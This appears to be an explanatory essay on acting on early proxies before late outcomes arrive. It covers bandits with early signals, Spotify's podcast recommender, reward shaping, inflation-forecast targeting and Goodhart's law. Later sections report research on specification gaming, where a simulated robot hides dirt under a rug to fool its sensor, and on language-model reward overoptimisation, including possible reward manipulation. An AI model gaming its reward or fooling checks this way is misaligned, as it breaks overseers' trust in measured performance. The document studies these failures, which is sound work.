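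A second test used purchases from an online marketplace, with proxies measured after two days and outcomes after seven. Both factored versions beat the direct forecaster when new items arrived every day. When the mix of items changed slowly, the residual version did about as well as the direct forecaster, and the plain factored version did worse. The residual version was therefore the safer choice, because it relied on the proxy at first and depended on it less once outcomes came in.

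### When an early signal shortens the wait

Esposito and colleagues studied early signals in the bandit problem, where the learner also chooses. After each action A, the learner immediately observes a signal S, and d rounds later it observes the loss, which depends on A only through S. Let |S| be the number of values the signal can take. If each value has a fixed average loss, the smallest regret the learner can guarantee is of order

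√((K + min(|S|, d))T)

With 10 options, 10,000 rounds and a lag of 100, a signal with 3 values reduces this figure from 1,049 to 361. A signal with 50 values reduces it to 775, and one with 100 or more doesn't reduce it. The result holds even if the link between options and signals changes arbitrarily. A company can therefore learn from clicks even if different adverts attract them every day, as long as a click is always worth the same.

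The algorithm that Esposito and colleagues propose, MetaBIO, works alongside an ordinary bandit algorithm designed for delays:

1. The ordinary algorithm chooses an action, and MetaBIO observes the signal.
2. If MetaBIO has already seen at least d losses for that value of the signal, it passes their average (adjusted slightly downwards) to the ordinary algorithm as if it were the actual loss.
3. Otherwise it waits for the actual loss to arrive.

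The learner needs to wait in at most about 2 × |S| × d rounds, where |S| is the number of values the early signal can take and d is the lag in rounds. With 3 values and a lag of 100, this is 600 rounds out of 10,000. After those rounds, the learner can act almost as if there were no lag.

A signal with too many values doesn't help because the learner has to estimate an average loss for each value. In a simulation with 14 values and a lag of only 4 rounds, MetaBIO did worse than the algorithm that ignored the signals. Merging similar values would speed up learning, but if the merged values have different average losses, the loss may no longer depend on A only through S.

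If the average loss for each signal value can shift arbitrarily, the best guarantee is again √((K + d)T), as if there were no signal. Esposito and colleagues prove this with a simple case in which one action always produces signal 2 and all the others always produce signal 1. The learner can work out the signal from its own choice, so observing it adds nothing. When the losses vary in the worst possible way, the problem becomes an ordinary two-option bandit with a lag of d, where regret of order √(dT) is unavoidable.

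This result covers the worst case. A signal whose meaning drifts slowly may still be useful, because last month's outcomes are still a rough guide to this month's. But if conditions can reverse the relation between S and Y, as potassium did with leaf colour and yield, the learner can discover the reversal only from late outcomes.

### Podcasts and a two-month outcome

Early data often arrive as a stream, and the outcome becomes more predictable each day. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) used such a stream to recommend new podcasts at Spotify. Its Y is the number of days a listener returns to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it. No listener has a full record for a show released last week, but every listener's record grows daily.

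The learner updates its belief about each show's average return days with a *Bayesian filter*, which weighs prior belief against new data, as the Skeena manager weighed the forecast against the fish count. McDonald and colleagues assume that a show's average daily return rates come from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and that each listener's record is the show's average plus noise with covariance V. They estimate μ, Σ and V from older shows. The matrix Σ describes how strongly above-average returns in one week go with above-average returns in another, so the filter can use data from day 5 to revise its estimate for day 50.

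With a single early measure S, averaged over m listeners, the update becomes

new estimate of Y = average Y + c / (v + n/m) × (S − average S)

new variance of Y = old variance of Y − c² / (v + n/m)

Here c is the covariance of S and Y across shows, v is the variance of S across shows, and n is the variance of S among listeners to the same show. Suppose that shows average 3.5 return days over the whole period, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 1.0 return days in the first ten, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose also that the two are correlated at 0.8, and that the standard deviation among listeners to one show is 1.5. If a new show's listeners have averaged 1.25 return days after ten days, the belief about it depends on how many listeners there were:

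| Listeners so far | Estimate of Y | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 1.05 |
| Unlimited | 4.5 | 0.90 |

More listeners reduce the noise, but early returns predict later ones imperfectly, so only waiting for the later returns can bring the standard deviation below 0.90.

The learner chooses a show by *Thompson sampling*. It draws a random value of Y from its belief about each show and recommends the show with the highest draw. If it had to choose between the show with 100 listeners in the table and one that nobody has heard yet, it would recommend the unheard show about a third of the time. This randomness matters when feedback is late, because a learner that always chose the highest estimate would keep making the same recommendation until new data changed its belief.

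McDonald and colleagues fitted μ, Σ and V to 200 shows released in late 2021 and tested the method on 200 shows released in early 2022, using real listening records. Over 180 simulated days, they compared it with three alternatives that also used Thompson sampling. One waited for the full record, another used only whether listeners came back the next day, and an unrealistic "oracle" had the full record immediately.

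The learner that waited did badly for the first 60 days because it had no outcomes to learn from. The one that used next-day returns did about as well as the Bayesian filter for a month, but then stopped improving. It had settled on a few shows that did well on the second day but weren't the best over two months. The filter's regret was closer to the oracle's than to either realistic alternative's.

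The extended version, *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), includes a harder test in which a new show replaces one of the 60 each day. Each show is available for only 60 days, so it is about to leave when its first full records arrive. In this test, waiting for the outcome worked no better than using next-day returns, and the filter had less than half the cumulative regret of either.

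The filter's success depended on a prior fitted to older shows. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the fitted values with uninformative ones, its regret rose to about the level of the learner that waited. The method therefore needs older shows that resemble the new ones, much as a surrogate index needs comparable data. Unlike the index, though, the filter can correct for a bad prior, because each show's own outcomes eventually arrive and outweigh it.

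Zhang and colleagues also showed that, if the prior is correct, early data multiply their upper limit on regret by e^(−V), where V (here a single number, not the noise matrix) is the information that the early data add about a show's average outcome. For normal distributions, e^(−V) is the standard deviation of the belief with the early data divided by the standard deviation without them. In the example with 100 listeners, this ratio is 1.05/1.50, or 0.70, so the limit falls by 30 per cent. If the early data contain no information, the factor is 1 and the learner gains nothing by using them instead of waiting.

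Spotify then tested the filter on real users for two months. Its existing system ranked each show by multiplying the probability that a listener would try it by the number of days they were then expected to listen over the next 60 days. The system couldn't estimate those days for newly released shows, so it gave them all a default value. The new version used the filter to estimate the days from partial records. Among recently released shows, each recommendation shown to a user led to nearly 30 per cent more first listens and over 50 per cent more minutes of listening in the following 60 days. Across all shows, minutes rose by over 10 per cent, although slightly fewer recommendations led to a first listen.

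This is good evidence for updating beliefs from partial data, but not for the bandit algorithm as a whole. The version Spotify tested ranked shows by their estimates, without Thompson sampling, because exploration wasn't a priority for the team running the test. The test also compared it with a system that waited for outcomes, so the result doesn't show how much better the filter is than a short-term proxy.

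### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

When a task takes many actions to complete, a learner rewarded only at the end may take very long to find out which actions helped. *Reward shaping* adds rewards for early signs of progress, but it can change which behaviour earns the most. Suppose a task has a start, a halfway point and a goal worth 10, and the designer adds 5 for each arrival at the halfway point. A learner that goes straight to the goal earns 15. A learner that walks back and forth between the start and the halfway point earns 5 per trip, so it has earned more after four trips and can continue indefinitely. For the same reason, a learner rewarded for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles.

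Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s of the task a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. Moving from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Over n steps, the extra rewards add up to

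[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Shaping therefore changes the total for every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

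Suppose that in the example γ is 1, the halfway point has a potential of 5, and the start and the goal each have a potential of 0. Reaching the halfway point adds 5, and leaving it in either direction subtracts 5. A round trip now earns nothing, and going to the goal earns 5 − 5 + 10 = 10, the same as without shaping. When γ is 1, the last term doesn't shrink, so every state in which the task can end needs the same potential.

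Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward makes the learner prefer a worse policy in some tasks. A designer who knows nothing more about the task therefore can't be sure that such a reward is safe.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common algorithms, a learner with shaping rewards makes exactly the same updates as one that has no shaping and starts with the potentials as its initial estimates of each state's value. This gives another explanation of why the method is safe. The early signal acts as a starting guess, like the prior in the podcast filter. It speeds up learning if it is good and slows it down if it is bad, and later rewards correct it either way.

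The cancellation protects the goal only if the true reward eventually arrives. If training always stops after n steps, before the true reward, the learner has only the extra rewards to learn from, and these add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). It therefore learns to end in a state with a high potential, and the potential becomes a proxy reward.

### Deciding when to measure

The methods above assume that measuring has no side effects, but it can affect the outcome. HeartSteps, a phone app, sends users walking suggestions and can use surveys to measure how committed they are to being active. Too many surveys make users lose interest in the app, so later suggestions work less well. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats sending a survey as an action. At each step, the learner first decides whether to measure the hidden state (here,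 commitment) and then what else to do.

They show that the value of measuring is the sum of an immediate effect and a delayed effect. The immediate effect is the benefit of choosing the next action with better information, which is never negative because the learner could ignore the answer. The delayed effect is how measuring itself changes later rewards, for example by reducing engagement.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a suggestion is worth 2 to a committed user and −2 to an uncommitted one, and that the learner estimates a 60 per cent chance that the user is committed. Without a survey, sending the suggestion is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 on average. With a survey, the learner sends it only to a committed user, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average. The survey adds 0.8, so it is worth sending only if the engagement lost is worth less than that. If the estimate is already 95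 per cent, the survey adds only 0.1. If suggestions help both kinds of user, the answer wouldn't change what the learner does, and the survey has no immediate benefit.

The learner may need to keep measuring even after it understands the system perfectly. When the only unknown is the average reward of each action, the learner's estimates improve with experience and it needs to measure less. But a user's commitment keeps changing, so old measurements go out of date. Salmon managers have to count fish every year for the same reason, however well they know the river.

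Gao and colleagues tested their algorithm on 42 simulated users, each based on a real HeartSteps participant, and compared it with always sending the survey and never sending it. When surveys did no harm, always sending them was best and the algorithm was a close second. When surveys did harm and commitment made little difference to which action was best, never sending them was best. When surveys did harm and commitment mattered more, the algorithm clearly did best in some cases but did worse than never sending them in others. The paper's text and chart labels are inconsistent about whether it did best at the lower or the higher level of harm, though the lower level would make more sense.

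The result also depended on what the learner could observe without sending surveys. In most of the simulations, it could observe how often users were active unprompted, which is a rough sign of commitment. When Gao and colleagues removed the link between commitment and this activity, the learner that never sent surveys earned much less.

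## Is it better to target a proxy or a forecast of the outcome?

A central bank that raises interest rates today must wait a year or more to see much effect on inflation. More expensive borrowing first reduces spending, and weaker spending then slows price rises. The action, A, is the interest rate, and the late outcome, Y, is inflation. Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, puts the lag at one and a half to two years, and other shocks affect prices in the meantime. Unlike a podcast service, which can learn from many shows at once, a central bank has only one economy to learn from, and the effects of its decisions overlap.

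Central banks have therefore looked for earlier signals, such as growth in the money stock (cash plus bank deposits). A bank can use money growth as an *intermediate target*, choosing a path for it and moving interest rates to keep it on that path. Or it can use money growth as an *information variable*, using it to help forecast inflation and moving interest rates to bring the forecast to the desired level. Operators of a distillation column have a similar choice between holding a tray temperature constant and using it to estimate purity.

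### What a money target leaves out

In the 1970s most industrialised Western countries chose the intermediate target. Friedman calls this the decade's most significant development in domestic central banking practice in *The Inefficiency of Short-Run Monetary Targets for Monetary Policy* (1977). From 1975, Congress required the chairman of the US Federal Reserve to report money-growth targets every quarter.

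Benjamin Friedman argued in 1975 that targeting money growth discards information. Suppose money grows faster than planned. People may be borrowing in order to spend, which will raise inflation, or they may have moved savings into bank deposits, which won't. A central bank with a money target raises interest rates in both cases. If it instead treats money growth as one piece of evidence, it also looks at spending, wages and credit, and raises rates only as far as the evidence as a whole points to higher inflation.

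Friedman (1984), in *The Value of Intermediate Targets in Implementing Monetary Policy*, later found no compelling evidence that any one variable deserved special treatment. Friedman (1993) added that a central bank that makes decisions often enough is in practice using even a formal target as an information variable.

A single target is still attractive because outsiders can easily check whether the bank has hit it. In *Selecting Monetary Targets in a Changing Financial Environment*, Kane (1982) compares the bank to a marksman who aims at a nearer object because the real target is hard to see. This works best if the nearer object makes aiming easier, stays in a fixed relation to the real target and gives opponents no easy defence. Kane thought that the money targets proposed for the United States had never met all three conditions at once.

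### Goodhart's remark and the failure of money targets

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, discussed money targets in "Problems of Monetary Management", a paper he presented at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. In his own account, reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he explains that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have weakened the old statistical relations anyway. But he was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

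He therefore proposed, as a humorous aside, a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly put it more simply: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

Steele (1999) explains in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real regularities that depend on the institutions of the time, not coincidences. For example, for much of 1973 to 1980 the Bank of England penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, so banks arranged loans that did not appear in the money figures. When the penalties ended in 1980, much of this lending returned to the banks' books and the measured money stock jumped.

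In 1980, Margaret Thatcher's government made money targets central to its economic plan. It aimed for broad money to grow by 7 to 11 per cent in the first year, but it grew far faster. Inflation still fell, from 18 per cent in 1980 to below 5 per cent in 1983. Anyone judging policy by broad money alone would have thought it much too loose.

Many people blamed the severe US recession of 1982 on the Federal Reserve's attempt to control money growth, according to Woodford (1994) in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*. By the end of the decade, McCallum observed in *Targets, Indicators, and Instruments of Monetary Policy* that the Federal Reserve was no longer following its official money targets to any significant extent. Fuhrer quotes Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan telling Congress in 1993 that money's historical relations with income and prices had "largely broken down".

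It is hard to say how much of this the targets caused, because banking was changing quickly for other reasons. A relation can also disappear because a central bank is using it well. Woodford shows this with a model that can be written as

Y = U + A + e

where Y is inflation's distance from its target, U is an inflationary pressure the bank can observe, A is the effect of its action and e is unpredictable. A bank that offsets the pressure exactly sets A = −U, which leaves Y = e. A statistician would then find no relation between U and inflation and might advise the bank to ignore U. If the bank did so, inflation would start to follow U again. This can't be the main explanation for Britain in the 1970s, when inflation was far from stable.

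### Setting the forecast equal to the target

Svensson proposed making the bank's own inflation forecast the intermediate target. His model, simplified here by leaving out one outside influence, has two equations. In year t, π(t) is inflation, i(t) is the interest rate and g(t) is the *output gap*, the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its sustainable level:

π(t+1) = π(t) + αg(t) + ε(t+1)

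g(t+1) = βg(t) − γ(i(t) − π(t)) + η(t+1)

In the first equation, inflation rises after a year in which output was above its sustainable level. In the second, part of the output gap carries over from the previous year, and a high real interest rate, i − π, reduces it. The model takes a real rate of zero as neutral. The shocks ε and η are unpredictable.

The interest rate in year t therefore affects output in year t+1 and inflation in year t+2. To forecast that inflation, write the first equation one year later:

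π(t+2) = π(t+1) + αg(t+1) + ε(t+2)

Then substitute the original equations for π(t+1) and g(t+1), and replace the future shocks with their expected value, zero:

forecast = π(t) + α(1 + β)g(t) − αγ(i(t) − π(t))

Setting the forecast equal to the inflation target, π*, gives the interest rate:

i(t) = π(t) + (π(t) − π*)/(αγ) + g(t)(1 + β)/γ

Suppose α and β are 0.5, γ is 1 and the target is 2 per cent (all invented values). Inflation is 3 per cent and the output gap is 1 per cent. The bank sets the rate at 3 + 1/0.5 + 1.5 = 6.5 per cent. If no shocks follow, the economy develops like this:

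| Year | Inflation (%) | Output gap (%) | Interest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | −3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

It is too late for the bank to affect inflation in year 1, so inflation rises. That year the bank cuts the rate to 2 per cent, even though inflation is at its highest, because the weak economy is already bringing it down. A bank that responded only to current inflation would keep the rate high and correct the same error twice.

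An output gap of −3 per cent is a deep recession, and most central banks also care about output. Svensson shows that such a bank should close only part of the gap between forecast inflation and the target each year:

two-year forecast = π* + c × (one-year forecast − π*)

Here c is between 0 and 1, and is larger if the bank cares more about output. If the bank gives squared output gaps half the weight of squared inflation errors and hardly discounts the future, c is about 0.5 in this example. The one-year forecast is 3.5 per cent, so the bank aims for 2.75 per cent in year 2 and sets the rate at 5 per cent instead of 6.5. The output gap is then −1.5 per cent in year 1 and halves each year after that. These gaps also add up to −3, but the bank has spread the loss over several years.

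### Why the forecast is the best intermediate target

For a bank that cares only about inflation, the expected squared miss splits into two parts:

expected (inflation − target)² = (forecast − target)² + variance of the forecast error

In Svensson's model, the interest rate affects the forecast but not the forecast error, which consists of ε(t+1), αη(t+1) and ε(t+2), all shocks that occur after the bank has acted. The bank therefore can't do better than to set the forecast equal to the target.

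Svensson also compares the forecast with other possible intermediate targets. No variable available today correlates more closely with inflation in two years than the forecast does, because the forecast already uses everything the bank knows. The bank can also see the forecast immediately and control it more closely than inflation itself. The rule is easy to explain, since a forecast above the target means interest rates should go up.

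To compare this with a money target, Svensson adds an equation in which the demand for money rises with prices and output and falls with the previous year's interest rate. Suppose each extra percentage point on the interest rate lowers money demand by 1 per cent, and the rate was 3 per cent the year before the example starts. To make money grow by 2 per cent, which matches 2 per cent inflation in the long run, the bank would set the rate at 3.5 per cent in year 0. It would then forecast 3.5 per cent inflation for year 2.

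A money target can also create a problem where there was none. Suppose inflation and the interest rate are both at 2 per cent and the output gap is zero, but people are temporarily holding 1 per cent more money than usual. As they run down the extra money, money growth will be only 1 per cent next year. To raise it to the 2 per cent target, the bank has to cut the interest rate to 1.5 per cent, which raises the inflation forecast to 2.25 per cent. A bank targeting the inflation forecast would leave the rate at 2 per cent.

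A central bank could avoid these errors by calculating a new money target each year from all its data. But the inflation forecast would then determine the interest rate, and the money target would only make the policy harder to understand. Svensson suggests that Germany's Bundesbank may have been doing something like this, because it often let money miss its target when the inflation forecast was satisfactory.

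All of this depends on the model. If γ is 0.5 instead of 1, a rate of 6.5 per cent leaves inflation in year 2 at about 2.9 per cent, not the 2 per cent the bank forecast. The estimator on the distillation column had the same fault, staying on target while the product drifted. The bank would get a warning after one year, when the output gap was −1.25 per cent instead of the expected −3.

The model also leaves out people's expectations of future policy. Svensson and Woodford point out that a bank can face an easier trade-off between stable inflation and stable output if people expect it to keep responding to today's shock in later years. People will expect this only if the bank does so, and a rule that starts afresh each year doesn't guarantee that it will.

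### When the bank steers by other people's forecasts

A bank that doubts its own model might prefer to follow outside forecasters. Hall and Mankiw suggested this for a related target, total spending in the economy. Woodford's reply uses the same equation, Y = U + A + e, but now assumes that the forecasters can observe U while the bank sees only their published forecast, S. The bank responds with A = −λS, where λ is how strongly it responds.

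The forecasters know that the bank will respond, so they forecast S = U − λS, which gives

S = U/(1 + λ)

The table shows what happens when U is 1:

| Strength of response (λ) | Forecast (S) | Action (A) | Expected inflation above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.09 | −0.91 | 0.09 |

With λ = 1, the bank can infer that the forecast is only half of U, so it should double its response to λ = 2. Forecasters will then predict only a third of U, and the bank should raise λ to 3. The best response to a given set of forecasts is always 1 + λ, so the two sides never settle. If the bank succeeded completely, forecasters would always predict inflation on target, and their forecasts would contain no information about U.

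The bank could come close to its target by choosing a very large λ, but it would then depend on very small differences between forecasts. With λ = 10, a forecast error of 0.1 changes the action by 1, which is as large as the action needed to offset U.

Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found a similar problem in a fuller model in which prices adjust slowly. If the bank strictly targets private forecasts, there is typically no outcome in which everyone's expectations are correct. They also found that rules based on forecasts are prone to the opposite problem, in which many outcomes are possible and expectations determine which one occurs. In an earlier example of Woodford's, the bank expands the money supply whenever it takes an interest-rate gap as a sign that people want to hold more money. If it responds strongly enough, people who expect inflation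 can push up interest rates, which leads the bank to create the money that causes the inflation.

Woodford concludes that a central bank needs to know why a signal predicts inflation. A signal that responds directly to the causes of inflation can stay useful after the bank starts acting on it, but one that reflects people's expectations is less likely to, because the bank's own policy changes those expectations.

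To avoid the circularity, Svensson proposes that the bank target its own forecast, based on a model of how its interest rate affects inflation. The bank can then separate U from its response to U, as Joseph's controller did when it subtracted the effect of its own action from the temperature. Outside forecasters can still help if they tell the bank about U. Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, notes that Bernanke and Woodford had little objection to Svensson's proposal and would let a bank use private forecasts of the shocks in its own model.

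Woolsey himself objects that in their argument every forecaster has the same true model. In reality nobody has the true model, and the central bank's staff may be the ones who are wrong, so he thinks the bank should adjust its policy somewhat towards outside forecasts. This weakens the claim that outside forecasts become useless, but the circularity remains because competent forecasters will still allow for what they expect the bank to do.

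A bank that targets its own forecast could bring the forecast to 2 per cent by changing its assumptions instead of its interest rate. Svensson therefore wants banks to publish their models and judgements so that outsiders can compare forecasts. Until outsiders can verify the forecasts, he would base any penalties on actual inflation, as New Zealand did when it made its governor's job depend partly on inflation.

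### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* reports that the Bank of England, Sweden's Riksbank, Norges Bank and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand adopted versions of forecast targeting. Inflation after the pandemic severely tested this approach. In May 2021, the Bank of England forecast that inflation would be close to its 2 per cent target two years later. Inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022 and was still above 8 per cent in the second quarter of 2023.

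The Bank commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. His report, published in April 2024, found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and outside forecasters had done about as badly. He thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable in the circumstances. He also found outdated software and weaknesses in the Bank's main model. He recommended that the Bank publish alternative scenarios and put less emphasis on a single central forecast.

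The check that Svensson proposed, comparing the Bank's forecast with those of outsiders, would have caused little alarm in 2021 because most outsiders made the same mistake.

In a bulletin for the Bank for International Settlements in January 2023, Claudio Borio, Boris Hofmann and Egon Zakrajšek reported that money growth had picked up before inflation did, and that countries with faster money growth had markedly higher inflation. They concluded that taking money growth into account would have improved inflation forecasts. But they also found that money growth and inflation were almost unrelated when inflation was low, so their work supports using money as an information variable but not as a fixed target.

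## What goes wrong when the proxy is pursued hard between checks on the outcome?

A central bank moves its interest rate in small steps, a few times a year, whereas a learning algorithm can adjust a language model thousands of times before anyone measures Y. Every adjustment favours responses with a higher S. Selecting this heavily for S can break the relation between S and Y that made S useful, as Goodhart's law predicts.

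Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen.

### Four ways a proxy fails

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. An option can have a high S because it is good or because it was lucky, so the options with the highest S tend to be lucky ones. If Y and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the average Y among options with a given S is

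average Y + (S − average S) × V_Y / (V_Y + V_N)

where V_Y and V_N are the variances of Y and of the noise. If the variances are equal, an option that scores 4 above average is really only 2 above average. The controller gains less than it expected, but a higher S still means a higher Y. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest of the four problems to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction.

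Optimising a proxy hard is more dangerous when its errors are rare but large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect depends on how often very large errors occur. If the error distribution has a long tail, further optimisation can become useless or even harmful. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model scores every response correctly except for one in a thousand, which it overrates by 10. Picking the top scorer from 10 responses gives an average quality of 1.5, and picking from 100 gives 2.3. Picking from 1,000 gives only 1.4, because the pool usually contains an overrated response, which gets the top score.

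In *extremal* failure, selection pushes S beyond the range in which anyone observed its relation to Y. Suppose the true quality of an answer is x − 0.1x², where x is its length in hundreds of words, so quality is 0.9 at 100 words and 1.6 at 200. A reward model trained only on answers of about these lengths could fit a straight line and predict 7.2 for an answer of 1,000 words, whose true quality is zero. Even a model that is accurate within the ordinary range can fail if the relation changes outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed and height, whose relation changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

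*Causal* failure happens when the controller changes S without changing whatever used to link it to Y, as the company did when it sent notifications on day 7 to raise that day's activity. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example on a grid of 25 squares. A simulated robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty. After training on the sensor's count alone, the robot reached 23 out of a possible 24. It had covered two of the four patches of dirt and put none in the bin.

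Osei then trained a second robot with demonstrations of proper cleaning and a penalty for covering dirt or still carrying it at the end. This robot also reached 23, but it put two patches in the bin. The penalty targeted two tricks that Osei had already identified, and both robots worked on a single layout, so we can learn little from the result about tricks that nobody has foreseen.

In *adversarial* failure, someone else with different goals exploits the measure. British banks did this by arranging loans that did not appear in the money figures. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly untrue) story that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

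### What a longer lag makes worse

A longer lag does little to worsen regressional failure when the noise is normal. The controller can already estimate from old data how much to discount S, and it still moves in the right direction while it waits for Y. More unrelated events can affect Y over a longer lag, but they reduce the gain without reversing it.

Extremal failure gets much worse because the controller keeps moving while it waits for Y, and it moves further beyond the known range as L grows. The eventual measurement describes a policy the controller no longer uses, so a correction that fits the old policy may not fit the new one.

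Causal failure doesn't depend on distance. Osei's first robot went wrong as soon as it covered a patch of dirt, and one look under the rug would have revealed the problem. A longer lag increases the damage because the same action can be repeated more times before anyone looks. It also gives adversaries more time. A cobra breeder collects the reward immediately and can keep collecting it until officials count the wild snakes, which is the only point at which they discover the problem.

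### The overoptimisation experiment of 2022

Finding the point where optimisation starts to do harm takes many measurements of true reward, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a large reward model stand in for people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and they treated its score as the true reward. The experiment had three steps:

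1. The gold model chose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these choices. Their scores were the proxy rewards.
3. Gao and colleagues optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against a proxy reward, and recorded the gold score as they went.

They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With both methods the true reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. This is *overoptimisation*, pursuing a proxy reward past the point where the true reward starts to fall. For reinforcement learning, the results fitted the formula

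true reward = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the distance from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance is the square root of the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become, averaged over the new policy's responses. If a policy stops giving the worse half of its responses, each remaining response becomes twice as likely, so the divergence is log 2, or 0.69, and d is 0.83.

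For best-of-n, the formula is d(a − bd). Gao and colleagues proposed it after tests with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in true reward, because with such noise a higher proxy reward would still mean a higher true reward. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal failure. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial failure and warned that the formulas might not hold for models capable of manipulating the reward.

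### Later tests and a revision

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the true reward, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern recurring in training runs, where the training reward keeps rising after other evaluations have peaked.

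Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the result depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, which assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

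where σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, K is the KL divergence (d²), M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't gain much, and neither can one with too little data to show it where to go. Ten times as many comparisons raise the second limit by only about 2.3, so they justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

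Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A √(log M) curve accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak true reward. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about as well, so the exact form remains uncertain, but M and √M fitted much worse.

The formula gives an upper limit on the peak but doesn't describe the fall beyond it. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and their judge was again a model. In both experiments, the gold model scored each response immediately, so L was zero.

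### What a late check costs

The formula for reinforcement learning can show what happens when L is longer. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.3, the slope of the curve, a − b − b log d, is zero at d = e^((a − b)/b), or 10.3, where the true reward is 3.1. The reward falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b), or 28. The table shows what a controller ends up with if it keeps training until the result from the peak arrives.

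| Distance covered while waiting | Value of d on stopping | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 | 3.09 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 15.3 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 20.3 | 1.97 |
| 15 | 25.3 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 30.3 | −0.71 |

A controller that receives results ten units late loses over a third of the gain. If the delay exceeds about 18 units, it ends up with a worse policy than it started with, even though its proxy reward has probably risen throughout.

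Gao and colleagues found that when KL divergence was not penalized, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If training moves d by 1 unit a day and the late outcome takes ten days to measure, d overshoots by ten units.

The table is optimistic because it assumes that the controller can identify the peak as soon as the result from that point arrives. In practice the controller has to detect a fall in the true reward, and the curve is almost flat near the peak. Between d = 10 and d = 12 the true reward falls by only 0.04, which noise could easily hide. If the controller needs a fall of 0.4 to rule out noise, it has to wait for the result from d = 16. That result arrives when d is 26 and the true reward is down to 0.6.

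### Smaller steps, earlier checks and rollback

The overshoot is the speed of training multiplied by L, so halving either halves the overshoot. The loss shrinks faster than the overshoot because the curve is flat near the peak. Cutting the overshoot from ten units to five reduces the loss from 1.1 to 0.3. But at half the speed, the controller takes twice as long to reach the peak.

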